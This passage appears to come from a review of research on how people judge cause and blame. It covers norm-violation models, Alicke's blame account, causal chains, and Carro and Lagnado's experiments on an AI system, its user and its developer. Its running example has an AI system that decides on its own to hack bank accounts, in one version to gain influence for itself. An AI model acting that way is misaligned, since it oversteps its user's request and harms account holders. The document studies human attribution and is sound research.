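The other is Quillien's counterfactual effect size model, which in this structure always gives the square root of the SAMPLE figure. It defines the strength of a cause as the correlation between the cause and the outcome across all the possibilities that a person imagines. A lit match scores high because, in the forests a person imagines, fires mostly happen when there is a lit match and not otherwise. Oxygen scores low because it is present whether or not anything burns. In a later version by Quillien and Lucas, what people imagine also depends on what actually happened, as Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard note in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025).

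All three models predict inflation and superseding, but they differ in whether a broken norm raises a cause's rating more when the other cause broke one too. With the illustrative probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the increase under the necessity and sufficiency model is 0.10 if the other cause conformed and 0.35 if it didn't. The increase shrinks from 0.29 to 0.15 under SAMPLE and hardly changes under Quillien's model (0.19 and 0.20). Gill and colleagues, who had found in people that the increase is larger when the other cause also broke a norm, tested the models on 1,944 combinations of probabilities. The necessity and sufficiency model produced this pattern every time, Quillien's model 47% of the time and SAMPLE 30%. When the two causes were equally normal when they conformed and equally abnormal when they broke a norm, the other two models produced either no such pattern or a negligible one.

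With the coloured balls, however, SAMPLE and Quillien's model match people's ratings more closely than the necessity and sufficiency model does when Joe needs both balls to win. This is partly because of how people rate events that are certain. If every ball in the left box is green, drawing a green one can't correlate with anything, so Quillien's model gives it a rating of zero. People's ratings dropped sharply at that point, though not to zero, while the necessity and sufficiency model predicts no such sharp drop. Quillien's model also accounts for the small effect that Morris and colleagues found in disjunctive cases, where people rated one ball higher if the other was rarer. The necessity and sufficiency model can't, because its formula for these cases leaves out the other ball. It still fits the disjunctive ratings overall about as well as any of its competitors.

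Stories about rules support the necessity and sufficiency model, while games of chance support a different one. A catastrophe in the news is more like a story than a game of chance, which is a reason to prefer the necessity and sufficiency model here.

But the necessity and sufficiency model seems to predict too small a rise in ratings when both parties violate norms rather than conform. Suppose people imagine each party's conduct with the same probability p, which is high if both conform and low if both violate. The focal cause then scores 1 − p + p², which always lies between 0.75 and 1. Going from two conforming parties to two violating ones can therefore add at most 0.25, or 1.5 points if the model's scale from 0 to 1 stretches evenly over the seven-point scale. In Gill and colleagues' moral stories, it added about 1.87 points. The rival models do worse because, on the same assumption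 about p, they always predict a fall. With two faulty machine parts, the change was close to zero, which the necessity and sufficiency model can accommodate. Something may therefore raise the ratings of human wrongdoers but not those of faulty parts. Blame is an obvious candidate, though the two sets of stories also worded the question differently.

### Does blame drive the ratings?

The psychologist Mark Alicke has argued since the early 1990s that people who dislike what someone did want to blame them, and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) describes his best-known experiment. A driver collides with another car while speeding home to hide either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine from his parents. People rated the driver as more of a cause of the crash when he was hiding cocaine, although what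 he was hiding had nothing to do with the crash.

Justin Sytsma, a philosopher, replied that participants might have thought the cocaine had something to do with the crash. When he repeated the study, people also thought the driver with the cocaine was worse at driving, and driving ability is a fair thing to consider when judging what caused a crash.

Güver and Kneer tried to design a cleaner test. In their first story, Mark smokes at a music festival where Lauren is in charge of the stage effects. She launches coloured powder over the crowd, and nobody knows that it can burn. It catches fire on Mark's cigarette and people are hurt. In one version, Mark breaks no rule. In the others, he breaks a rule against smoking, breaks a rule against going topless, or fails to wear the green cap that the organisers asked everyone to wear for a world record attempt. A second story has the same design.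 Mark puts rubbish bags outside his building, sparks from a builder's saw set them alight, and the building burns. In the versions with a rule, it forbids leaving things by the entrance, requires blue bags when Mark uses grey ones, or requires a special sailor's knot.

Some participants read a single version. Others read the version without a rule side by side with one that had a rule, and rated both. The table shows how much breaking each rule raised Mark's causal rating, in standard deviations (by a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large).

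| Rule that Mark broke | Festival, one version | Festival, side by side | Rubbish bags, one version | Rubbish bags, side by side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant to the harm | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Sensible but irrelevant | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Pointless | 0.45 | about 0 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

The left-hand column for each story counts against the necessity and sufficiency model, at least on a simple reading. If Mark had worn the green cap, the powder would still have caught fire, so imagining him obeying the rule gives no reason to see him as a cause. A defender of the model could reply that a broken rule makes everything Mark did that day seem abnormal, including the smoking, so people imagine him not being there at all. The model could then still be right, but it would be much harder to predict which alternatives people will imagine.

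The side-by-side ratings suggest that people consider it a mistake to let a pointless rule influence their causal judgments. In the festival story, more than 80% of those who compared the missing cap with no rule gave Mark the same causal rating in both versions. When the rule was relevant, most people still gave different ratings, even though they could see that nothing else had changed. This is hard to explain if the whole effect is bias, though Güver and Kneer point out that some biases persist after people notice them.

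They also found that, once they controlled for blame, breaking a rule no longer had a reliable effect on the causal ratings. This is what Alicke would expect. But the same people gave both ratings, so the analysis can't establish that blame came first.

Deflation is the best evidence against the blame account. When either person alone could have set off the motion detector, people rated Billy as less of a cause if he broke the rule, but a wish to blame him should have raised his rating. The blame account also fits poorly with the results on unlikely events, faulty levers and good outcomes. Icard and colleagues conclude only that blame can't be the whole explanation, since they allow some role for people's reluctance to give wrongdoers credit.

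### Does "cause" mean "responsible"?

Participants might be answering a different question from the one psychologists think they asked. The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue that "cause" is ambiguous, so people asked whether Mark caused the fire sometimes say what they think brought it about and sometimes say whether they would hold him accountable. Sytsma argues that the ordinary concept of cause is itself partly moral, so people who give a rule-breaker a higher rating are using the word correctly. On either account, we would learn little from the ratings about how people think events are connected.

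Samland and Waldmann, like another group, found that broken rules affect judgments of cause when people read a story but not when they get figures. This may be the strongest evidence for their view, because a story about people encourages a moral reading of the question more than a table of frequencies does. Gill and colleagues mention a rival interpretation, that figures make people treat the task as a mathematical puzzle and set aside their ordinary way of thinking about causes.

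Sytsma's best evidence comes from his work on Alicke's driver and from later studies in which he told participants what the agent knew and wanted. When participants had this information, breaking a norm had only a marginal effect of its own on their causal ratings. This suggests that people use norms as a clue to what properly makes someone responsible.

Sytsma's view has trouble explaining why breaking a pointless rule affects judgments of cause. He holds that a violation should count only if it has some connection to the outcome, and a missing green cap has none. People also didn't think that Mark, who wasn't wearing the cap, had known or wanted what would happen. Güver and Kneer also tested whether people thought he should have foreseen the harm, and they argue that this can't explain the effect either, after correcting for hindsight. Sytsma could reply that people do find a pointless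 violation relevant to responsibility, but most dropped that opinion when they saw the two cases together.

Samland and Waldmann avoid this difficulty because they don't claim that people assign accountability sensibly. A weakness of their account is that it lets people switch between two meanings, which makes it compatible with nearly any result. The physical experiments are harder for them to explain. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg doubt that anyone who says a billiard ball went through a gate "because" another ball hit it is holding the second ball accountable. They also see no reason why, in disjunctive cases, someone assigning responsibility would pick the person who obeyed the rule.

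### Choosing the cause that tells the listener most

Kirfel and colleagues start from the fact that people usually name causes when talking to someone else. In their example, Suzy needed to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knew one subject well and the other badly, but her flatmate has forgotten which. If Suzy says she got in because she passed anatomy, the flatmate will guess that anatomy was the subject she expected to fail.

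To test this, they showed people animations of billiard balls and of the motion detector. In the billiard version, two balls each had to get past a separate barrier. One barrier let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Both balls got through and knocked a third ball through a gate. The first experiment had 154 participants. Among those who saw a conjunctive case, 89% picked the abnormal event as the explanation, compared with 32% of those who saw a disjunctive case. It made no difference whether the event was abnormal because it was unlikely or because it broke the boss's instructions.

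Participants then learned which cause someone called Ben had picked in a similar case, but not which cause was abnormal. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that Ben had picked the abnormal cause, they averaged 85 in conjunctive cases and 41 in disjunctive ones. In a second experiment, they knew whether Ben's cause was abnormal and had to guess whether the case was conjunctive or disjunctive. When his cause was abnormal, they were on average 74 out of 100 confident that both causes had been necessary. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives about 73 when applied to the participants' own choices of explanation. Of the 143 people in that experiment, 80 chose the abnormal cause in the conjunctive case and the normal one in the disjunctive case, while 44 chose the abnormal cause both times.

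If people infer this much from which cause is named, someone who hears that "the developer caused it" may conclude, before hearing any evidence, that the developer broke a rule. A headline with that claim could then damage a developer that had followed every procedure.

Kirfel and colleagues admit that this doesn't explain why people have these preferences. If everybody cited normal causes in conjunctive cases and abnormal ones in disjunctive cases, listeners could learn just as much by reversing their guesses. Harding and colleagues offer a reason for the actual pattern. They assume that a helpful speaker names the cause most useful to a listener who wants to change such outcomes but doesn't know what circumstances they will face.

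Their example is a house with a thatched roof that burns down in a drought. Suppose, for illustration, that the region has droughts 80% of the time and roofs there are thatched 30% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing whether the roof is thatched makes a difference only when there is a drought, which is 80% of the time. Changing whether there is a drought makes a difference only when the roof is thatched, which is 30% of the time. The speaker should therefore mention the roof, the abnormal cause. If either is enough for a fire, changing one makes a difference only when the other is absent. Changing the roof then makes a difference 20% of the time and changing the drought 70%, so the speaker should mention the drought.

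This proposal gives the right pattern for unusual events, but Harding and colleagues derive it only for those events and report no new experiment. Extending it to broken rules requires another assumption, perhaps that rules mark the conduct people can most easily get others to change. Harding and colleagues also see their proposal as compatible with the idea that people imagine alternatives. People would find the useful cause by imagining alternatives, and they would look for it because it is useful to a listener.

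### Where the theories disagree about an AI catastrophe

Suppose the developer ran every safety test, but reporters find that it broke a rule unrelated to the disaster, such as a deadline for filing its accounts. Under the necessity and sufficiency model, this shouldn't affect how much people see the developer as a cause, because filing on time wouldn't have prevented the disaster, and Sytsma would agree. Alicke would expect people to see the developer as more of a cause. Güver and Kneer's results suggest that he would be right about the public, because people would hear only one version of events and couldn't compare the developer with an otherwise identical one that had filed on time. A defence lawyer might reduce the effect by asking jurors to imagine the same disaster with the accounts filed on time.

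The theories also make different predictions about the AI system. On Alicke's account, people who think a machine can't deserve blame have no motive to exaggerate its causal role when it robs banks. If people instead compare what the system did with what it was supposed to do, its misconduct should raise its causal rating and lower the developer's, whether or not they think it can be blamed. The experiments on faulty levers and wires support this second prediction. In any case, many people may think a machine can deserve blame, since Carro and Lagnado's participants put substantial blame even on an AI system that had obeyed its user.

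The theories would differ most clearly in a case where two developers release rival systems at once and either system is enough to cause the catastrophe. If only one developer had tested its system, the careless developer would get a lower causal score than the careful one on the necessity and sufficiency model (0.3 against 0.8 on the figures used earlier), but should get a higher score on Alicke's account. The motion detector results favour the model, but the outcome there was an alarm going off, and people had little reason to be angry with Billy. Nobody has tested whether people still rate the norm-breaker as less of a cause when the outcome is mass death.

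If Harding and colleagues are right, the answer would also depend on who was asking. They borrow an old example of a road death, which a doctor attributes to bleeding, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to the brakes and a town planner to tall shrubs at the bend. After an AI catastrophe, the same expert might tell an engineer deciding what to fix that the cause was the system's training, and tell a legislator deciding what to regulate that it was the race.

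## How do distance, intention and knowledge affect who is judged the cause?

In the running example, the developer acts first and the AI system acts last, so the two causes also form a chain. People generally see events close to an outcome as more causal than distant ones, and Carro and Lagnado list this among the best-documented influences on causal judgment. The developer's distance from the outcome should therefore make people less likely to judge the developer the cause. But a broken rule can outweigh the effect of distance, and distance has less effect when someone intended the harm.

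### Earlier and later agents

*The good, the bad, and the timely* reports a large experiment about two colleagues, Alice and Zoe, who work in different rooms. Nobody knows that the company's central computer sends an empty email to a nonexistent address if both are logged in at once. Participants read one version of the story and said whether Alice, Zoe, both or neither caused the email. When the two logged in at the same moment, 81.5% said "both". When one logged in after the other, 39.5% said "both" and 43.9% named the later person alone.

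Other participants read that the company let only Alice log in in the mornings, so that someone would always be free to answer the phone. Zoe broke this rule by logging in at 9 am, and Alice logged in at 9:30. Although Zoe had acted first, 62.7% named her alone, and only 14.7% named Alice alone. Going first may still have made participants slightly less likely to name Zoe alone, since 80.4% did so when the two logged in at the same time.

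This is the most direct evidence that people can judge a distant rule-breaker to be more of a cause than a nearby agent who did nothing wrong, but the case was very mild. The email harmed nobody, and the rule about phones had nothing to do with it. The researchers also did not test a version in which both women broke a rule.

In some versions of the experiment, the computer deleted important customer information instead of sending an empty email. When the two women logged in together and nobody had broken a rule, 43.2% of participants said that neither woman caused the loss, compared with 11.1% when the outcome was the email. Many people seem unwilling to name anyone as the cause of a bad accident that nobody could have foreseen.

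### When one act makes the next possible

Alice's login did not help cause Zoe's, whereas releasing an AI system gives it the opportunity to misbehave. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments on chains of events that end in harm, such as a forest fire. When one event created the opportunity for another, people named the later event as the cause if both were physical, but named both events if they were human actions. So people may prefer the later agent as the cause even less when the earlier agent created the opportunity.

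When each event brings about the next, as in a row of falling dominoes, people tend to judge the first event the cause. The psychologist Barbara Spellman proposed in 1997 that they pick whichever event most raised the probability of the outcome. On her account, it matters whether racing only let a dangerous system out or also made it dangerous. If racing also made the system dangerous, the case is closer to the dominoes, and people should be more likely to judge the developer the cause.

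Human actions also attract more attention than physical events, wherever they come in the chain. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré compared two fires that each start when someone throws a lighted cigarette into a shrub. If the wind then fans the flames, people should trace the fire back to the smoker, but if a second person deliberately pours petrol on it, they should name that person instead. Similarly, in law, a third party's free, deliberate and informed act can break the chain between the first person and the harm. Courts also ask whether the first person could reasonably have foreseen that act.

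McClure and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary people apply a weaker version of this doctrine, since their participants named both human actions as causes. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm* (2026) reports a larger departure from it. In four experiments with 1,777 people in total, participants traced a series of connected human actions back to whoever started it and blamed that person for the harm at the end. They assigned more blame when the consequences were more severe. The experiments concerned behaviour that spreads from person to person, so they apply better to a developer whose early release prompted its rivals to rush than to one whose system robbed a bank.

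### Instigators and executors

Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, studied a chain in which the first person wants the second to do harm. They note that in earlier experiments, including one by Fincham and Shultz in 1981, the second person tended to act unknowingly or under a constraint the first had created. In their own story, loosely based on a real case, Adam hires Ben to attack Veronica, and she dies. Ninety British participants rated each man's causal responsibility from 0 to 100. Ben, who carried out the attack, averaged 89.9, and Adam averaged 75.0.

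In a second study, some participants read that Veronica survived with a damaged leg and later died when the injury made her fall down the stairs. Both men's causal ratings were somewhat lower in this version, though still above 75, and no longer reliably different from each other. Blame ratings did not reliably fall. In the running example, people die in the shortages that follow the hacking, which is a similar extra step. It might lower the causal ratings of both the developer and the system without much reducing the blame either receives.

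The third study, with 136 people, varied what each man wanted. Adam told Ben either to kill Veronica or only to "rough her up", and Ben killed her either on purpose or by accident.

| What Adam wanted | Cause: Adam | Cause: Ben | Blame: Adam | Blame: Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veronica's death | 88.9 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| Only a beating | 80.3 | 95.4 | 85.2 | 94.0 |

When Adam wanted the victim dead, participants did not reliably rate him lower than Ben as a cause, even though Adam was further from the killing. When Adam wanted only a beating, they rated him about 15 points lower than Ben. Ben's intention made no reliable difference to the gap. Cheung and colleagues suggest that foreseeability explains this, because a killing is easier to foresee for someone who ordered it than for someone who ordered a beating. If they are right, how strongly people rate a developer as a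 cause may depend more on what the developer wanted and expected than on how malicious the system seems. Many of these ratings were near the top of the scale, however, so the true differences could be larger than the measured ones.

A developer that only wanted to release a product early is further from the harm than Adam, who ordered a crime. Its lack of intention should count in its favour. *Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008) found that people rate intentional actions as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional ones. They also rate actions as more causal when the person could foresee the outcome.

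The person who carries out an act isn't always held more responsible than the person who decided on it. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), one company made the decisions about a faulty oil rig and another installed it, and an oil spill followed. Participants held the company that made the decisions more responsible. In the running example, the developer decided to release the system, but the system chose to rob banks, so neither was simply carrying out the other's plan.

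### Breaking a norm without knowing it

A racing developer might say that it didn't know what its system would do. Several experiments show that ignorance reduces the effect of a broken norm, but they cover two kinds of ignorance: not knowing that you are breaking a norm, and not knowing what your action will lead to.

In *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, Kirfel and Phillips (2022) took 29 published effects of broken norms on judgments of causation, freedom, happiness and other matters, and added a version of each story in which the person doesn't realise that they are breaking a norm. With 2,780 participants, they reproduced 18 of the original effects. In those 18, the average effect of a broken norm was 1.25 standard deviations when the person knew and 0.44 when they didn't. Participants also thought it less relevant to consider what an ignorant person could have done differently, which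 fits the idea that people judge causes by imagining alternatives. But ignorance should also matter if blame drives the ratings.

Only five of the nine effects on causal judgment replicated. Abnormal inflation replicated in four of the five cases tested, but abnormal deflation replicated in only one of four. The researchers had altered some of the stories and may have had too few people per story to find small effects. Still, these results are a reason to trust predictions about conjunctive cases, such as the running example, more than predictions about two rival systems that were each enough to cause a catastrophe.

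The developer in the running example knew that its own policy required the tests, so it could plead ignorance only of the consequences. Kirfel and Lagnado (2018), in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, tested the effect of such ignorance using unusual behaviour instead of broken rules. Tom parks in a market square every day, while Ben parks there only on Friday, when their two cars block a delivery truck. When both drivers knew about the truck from a sign, participants rated Ben as more of a cause than Tom (6.07 against 4.86 on a scale from 0 to 10). Without the sign, the difference disappeared.

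A year later, in *I know what you did last summer (and how often)* (2019), Kirfel and Lagnado suggested a reason. In their scenario, two co-workers cause a power cut by using two coffee machines on the same day, one of them for the first time that week. When the co-workers shared an office, people rated the occasional user as more of a cause than the regular user (5.52 against 4.54 on a seven-point scale). They also thought the occasional user was much more likely to have known what the other would do, having watched the regular user all week. When the co-workers worked on different floors and had never met, their causal ratings did not reliably differ. So people may rate someone who acts unusually as more of a cause because they assume that person could foresee the outcome.

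Kirfel and Lagnado limit this claim to human agents. It can't explain why an unlikely roll of the dice gets a higher causal rating, since dice have no knowledge. Applied to a race between AI developers, the claim suggests that taking risks others avoid would raise a developer's causal rating less if the public believed the developer had no idea what its system might do.

### What the developer knew before the release

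A developer can be ignorant because nobody could have known, or because it didn't look. Kirfel and Lagnado (2021) separated these cases in *Causation by Ignorance*. In one of their stories, Dr Jones gives a patient a new drug that causes leg cramps in people with a certain blood type. Each participant compared two versions of the story and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the doctor caused the cramps.

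| People | Doctor with the higher rating | Rating | Doctor with the lower rating | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 121 | Knew about the side effect | 6.22 | Didn't know | 3.96 |
| 150 | Saw an email about it but didn't read it | 5.73 | Never saw the email, because a spam filter deleted it | 3.52 |
| 133 | Didn't read an email that left out the side effect | 3.96 | Read that email | 3.07 |

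A developer that saw warning signs and released its system anyway most resembles the doctor who knew. The comparison is imperfect because seeing a warning sign is weaker than knowing, and the developer's lawyers would say the signs were ambiguous. In hindsight, the signs would probably look clearer to everyone else.

The developer in the running example resembles the doctor who left the email unread, since the tests it skipped would have exposed the problem. Failing to look seems to be a poor defence. That doctor's average of 5.73 is not far below the 6.22 for the doctor who knew, although the figures come from different groups of people. Participants also blamed the doctor heavily for not knowing (6.09 out of 7, against 2.75 when the spam filter was at fault).

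Ignorance is a better excuse if looking would have been useless. The doctors in the last row would have stayed ignorant either way, and the one who didn't read the email received an average rating of only 3.96. A developer that skipped tests would therefore have good reason to argue that the tests would have missed the problem. Even if it won that argument, it should still be judged a little more harshly than a developer that had run them, as the doctor who didn't read the email was judged more harshly than the one who did.

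A developer that ran its tests and found nothing is like the doctor with an average rating of 3.07. That is below the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average leaned towards denying that the doctor caused the cramps, although the doctor had given the drug. But when asked how things could have gone differently in the case where the spam filter deleted the email, 26% still suggested something the doctor could have done to find out. A careful developer could likewise expect some people to say that it should have run more tests.

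The difference between these developers should be larger for blame than for causation. Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by the person's state of mind, but base blame and punishment on both the state of mind and the causal link to the harm. People would therefore blame a developer more for knowing about the danger, both directly and because that knowledge makes the developer seem more of a cause.

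The experiments show how much knowledge matters for someone close to the harm, but it might matter less for someone further away. The doctor is not at the start of a chain, no later agent does anything wrong, and the harm is a cramp.

### When the distant norm-breaker comes out ahead

People would probably see the developer as more of a cause than the customer, and blame it more, because the customer acted later but asked only for money and broke no rule. Zoe's case supports this for causal ratings. For blame, *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010) found that people blamed an innocent person less because of a negligent person's causal role, but didn't blame the negligent person less because of the innocent person's role. So pointing out that the customer's request was also necessary would do little to reduce the developer's blame. The developer would probably also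 be rated above a system that traded only lawfully.

When an AI system robs banks, how people rate the developer as a cause relative to the system depends more on what the developer wanted and knew. Adam and Ben both did wrong, and people rated Ben as more of a cause when Adam hadn't wanted a death. By analogy, people should rate the system above a developer that neither wanted nor foresaw the robbery, though the developer's rating could still be high. The gap between Adam and Ben closed when Adam intended the death. It might also narrow for a developer that ignored clear warnings, but Cheung and colleagues varied only what the two men wanted, and knowing about a risk is different from wanting the harm.

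All this assumes that people judge the system as they would judge Ben. They might instead excuse it as a product of its training. Murray and Lombrozo's *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* replicated the finding that people similarly hold a person less responsible for an act that someone else manipulated them into. If people see the system as more like the wind that fans the flames, they should trace the catastrophe back to the developer, however many steps lie in between.

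## How do people divide cause and blame between an AI system, its user and its developer?

When an AI system picks a criminal way to reach a harmless goal, people rate it as much more of a cause than the user who set the goal, and they blame it more. They judge a developer that didn't test the system properly at least as harshly as the AI system. Carro and Lagnado found this in five experiments on an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In experiments on automated cars and office teams, people have often blamed the human more than the machine. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on the human's job and on which parties the participants could choose between.

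### The AI system and its user

In the basic story, which the running example draws on, a user called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides on its own to break into hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the losses run to millions of dollars. Fifty people rated both the system and Henry out of 100. On average, they rated the system higher as a cause (80.4 against 42.2), for blame (78.4 against 45.0) and for ability to foresee the losses (67.9 against 38.1).

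The gap could exist because the system acted last, because it broke the law when Henry hadn't, or because it seemed to know what it was doing. In their written explanations, participants pointed more to the system's conduct and state of mind than to its position in the chain. Of these explanations, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

The second experiment varied how much the system decided for itself. As the first section described, when Henry ordered the hacking and the system obeyed, people rated Henry higher. When the system itself chose hacking as the means, its causal rating was 79.5 and Henry's was 50.9. In a third version, Henry made no request and only told the system that he had political ideas and wanted to fund a campaign. The system worked out that money would increase its own influence and robbed the bank. Its ratings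 (78.1 for cause and 73.2 for blame) were almost the same as when it had chosen only the means, so seeking power for itself drew no more blame than finding a bad way to carry out a request.

Henry's ratings still averaged 48.0 for cause and 49.4 for blame in that third version, although he had only talked about his plans. People apparently give a fair amount of blame to any user who appears in the story, so a rating in the forties may not mean much.

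In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI system gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. The table shows these ratings next to the matching ones from the second experiment.

| Instruction | Cause: who gave it | Cause: who hacked | Blame: who gave it | Blame: who hacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
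| The AI tells Henry to hack the bank | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| Henry tells the AI to make money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI tells Henry to make money | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

If the instruction was to hack the bank, people rated the human higher in either role. If it was only to make money, they rated whoever chose the hacking higher, but a human who made that choice was rated about 13 points higher for cause and 20 points higher for blame than an AI system that did the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free to refuse. The last section's comparison between a misaligned system and Ben, the hired attacker, holds up fairly well, because people treat the system as more than a tool, though they assign it somewhat less cause and blame than a human.

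### Adding the developer

The fourth experiment, with 159 participants, is the closest to the running example. It added a developer to two of the earlier stories.

In one scenario, Henry orders the hacking. The developer's own security tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways of attacking it, but the developer released it anyway to get to market ahead of competitors. In the other, Henry asks only for money and the system chooses to hack. The developer hadn't run sufficient security tests by the standards of the field, and experts say such tests could have revealed the problem. Henry had also left the system unattended while he went grocery shopping, although the developer says it expects users to keep watch.

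| | User | AI system | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User orders the hacking, developer races: cause | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| The same story: blame | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| The same story: could foresee the outcome | 71.3 | 53.5 | 80.8 |
| AI chooses the hacking, developer tests too little: cause | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| The same story: blame | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| The same story: could foresee the outcome | 25.1 | 60.5 | 61.7 |

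When the AI system chose the hacking, participants blamed the developer more than the system. The developer also had the higher causal rating, though that gap was just too small to rule out chance. (The discussion in the paper singles out the AI as significantly more blameworthy, but the averages in its appendix put the developer ahead.)

This counts against the last section's prediction, drawn from the case of Adam and Ben, that people would rate a misaligned system above a developer that hadn't wanted a robbery. One likely reason is that Adam only hired Ben, whereas the developer made the system. Carro and Lagnado think people give a large causal role to any human who seems to have even a little control over what an AI system does.

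No participant read about a racing developer and a misaligned system together. The developer that raced had built a system that did as it was told, and the developer whose system went wrong by itself had no stated motive for testing too little. Participants thought the racing developer, which had seen its test results, was much better able to foresee the outcome, but they rated the two developers about the same for cause and blame. Racing and knowing about the danger may still have affected these ratings, because the stories also differ in what the user did. Knowing about the danger should raise the developer's ratings, as it did for the doctor who knew about the side effect, while a malicious user should lower them through superseding, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

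No version included a careful developer either, so we can't tell how much of the 82.2 for blame is due to the missing tests and how much the developer would have got just for building the system.

### Who loses when another party joins the story?

Carro and Lagnado also report that including the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI system's. When the system chose the hacking, the user's causal rating fell from 50.9 without the developer to 38.1 with it, and his blame rating fell from 49.7 to 36.4. The system's ratings fell by only about five or six points, which could be due to chance. If this is right, a developer that admits its own failings can reduce the blame on its customer but not on its AI system.

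The comparison is imperfect, though, because the figures without the developer come from the second experiment, where the story also mentioned that Henry wanted the money for a political campaign. The first experiment is a closer match to the fourth because neither mentioned the campaign. Henry's causal rating in the first experiment was only 42.2. Compared with that experiment, adding the developer lowers Henry's causal rating by 4 points and the system's by 7, and lowers Henry's blame by 9 points and the system's by 10. These differences are rough because the first experiment had only 50 people, but they don't suggest that the user benefits more than the system does. They are also consistent with a modest superseding effect, in which the developer's failure makes the system seem less of a cause.

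The fifth experiment split the AI system into a language model, which interprets Henry's request and works out the steps, and a separate "agentic tool", which steals the login details and moves the money. When Henry had asked only for money, participants rated the tool higher than the model for both cause (78.4 against 68.7) and blame (79.3 against 69.9), even though the model had directed the tool to hack. As with Adam and Ben, participants gave higher ratings to the one that carried out the act. This could matter when one company supplies the model and another builds the product that acts on its output, but nobody has asked participants to choose between two such companies.

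Henry's causal rating fell further in this version, to 25.0, the lowest for any user in the five experiments. The fifth experiment added no human, only a more detailed account of the machine. Carro and Lagnado had suggested, based on the fourth experiment, that a new human in the story affects only how people judge the other humans, but here the user's rating fell without one. A fuller account of what went wrong inside the system may be enough to make the user seem unimportant.

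Participants' estimates of how likely the losses would have been without each party showed a similar pattern. In the second experiment, when Henry had ordered the hacking, they rated the likelihood of the losses without him at 24 out of 100. The rating was 59 when the story also included a developer that had released the system despite its test results. Perhaps participants reasoned that somebody else would eventually have misused such a system.

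### Why experiments on cars and office teams disagree

In Awad and Levine (2020), participants judged cases in which a car kills a pedestrian while two drivers, each either a human or a machine, share control of it. The first drives, and the second is supposed to step in if the first makes a mistake. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one, whether human or machine. But if the first failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, they rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale that combined blame and causal responsibility.

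Participants held the machine less responsible when a human was present. As the main driver, it averaged 57.2 when its backup was human and 68.0 when its backup was another machine, although the cars did the same thing. A fully automated car with no human driver averaged 75.6. These ratings combine those of participants who judged the car with those of participants who judged the company that designed it, so they don't show whether the human's presence lowered the company's ratings as much as the car's. The effect may also be smaller than these figures suggest, since a later study with 2,000 people found a gap of only 2.6 points between human and machine.

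*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so they didn't excuse the machine on the grounds that it was a worse driver.

Henry also failed to supervise a machine, but participants rated his blame at only 36.4. They probably blamed the backup driver more because a backup driver's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, and everyone knows that drivers must watch the road. Henry had a duty to watch the AI assistant while it worked only because the developer said so, and participants don't seem to have taken that duty very seriously.

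When people judge a machine by itself, they can be harsher on it than on a human. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave some participants stories about human drivers and others the same stories about automated cars. In both experiments, with 198 and 317 people, the automated cars got more blame overall for the same mistakes, though the differences were small. Participants thought the automated cars were more likely to make mistakes, so they weren't blaming them for falling short of high expectations. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard. Among participants who judged automated cars, those who trusted such cars more also blamed them more.

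Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found the opposite when they compared a robot with a human employee and a company. In their scenario, each manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The versions differ in whether the manager knows about the pollution, and in whether many people fall seriously ill or rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody does. The 513 participants blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less. They were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" what it was doing as to say this of the human or the company, and they still said so when they could choose the weaker description that it "had information".

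Participants in Stuart and Kneer's experiment blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, a catastrophe could shift blame from the AI system to its developer. But they didn't ask participants about anyone behind the robot, and the drop in blame was reliable only when the robot knew about the pollution. Carro and Lagnado's participants still heavily blamed a system that had cost people millions of dollars, though nobody had died.

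Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, told people that a pair of workers at a bank had mishandled loan applications. The pair was either two humans or a human and an AI system, and nothing in the story showed which of them had made the error. In one experiment, 602 participants divided responsibility between the two on sliders. When the team had falsified clients' financial details, the first employee, who was human in both versions, got about 65 out of 100 with an AI partner and 51 with a human one. Participants who imagined being a human member of the team also took on more responsibility themselves when their partner was an AI system, by about 10 points in one experiment and 7 in another.

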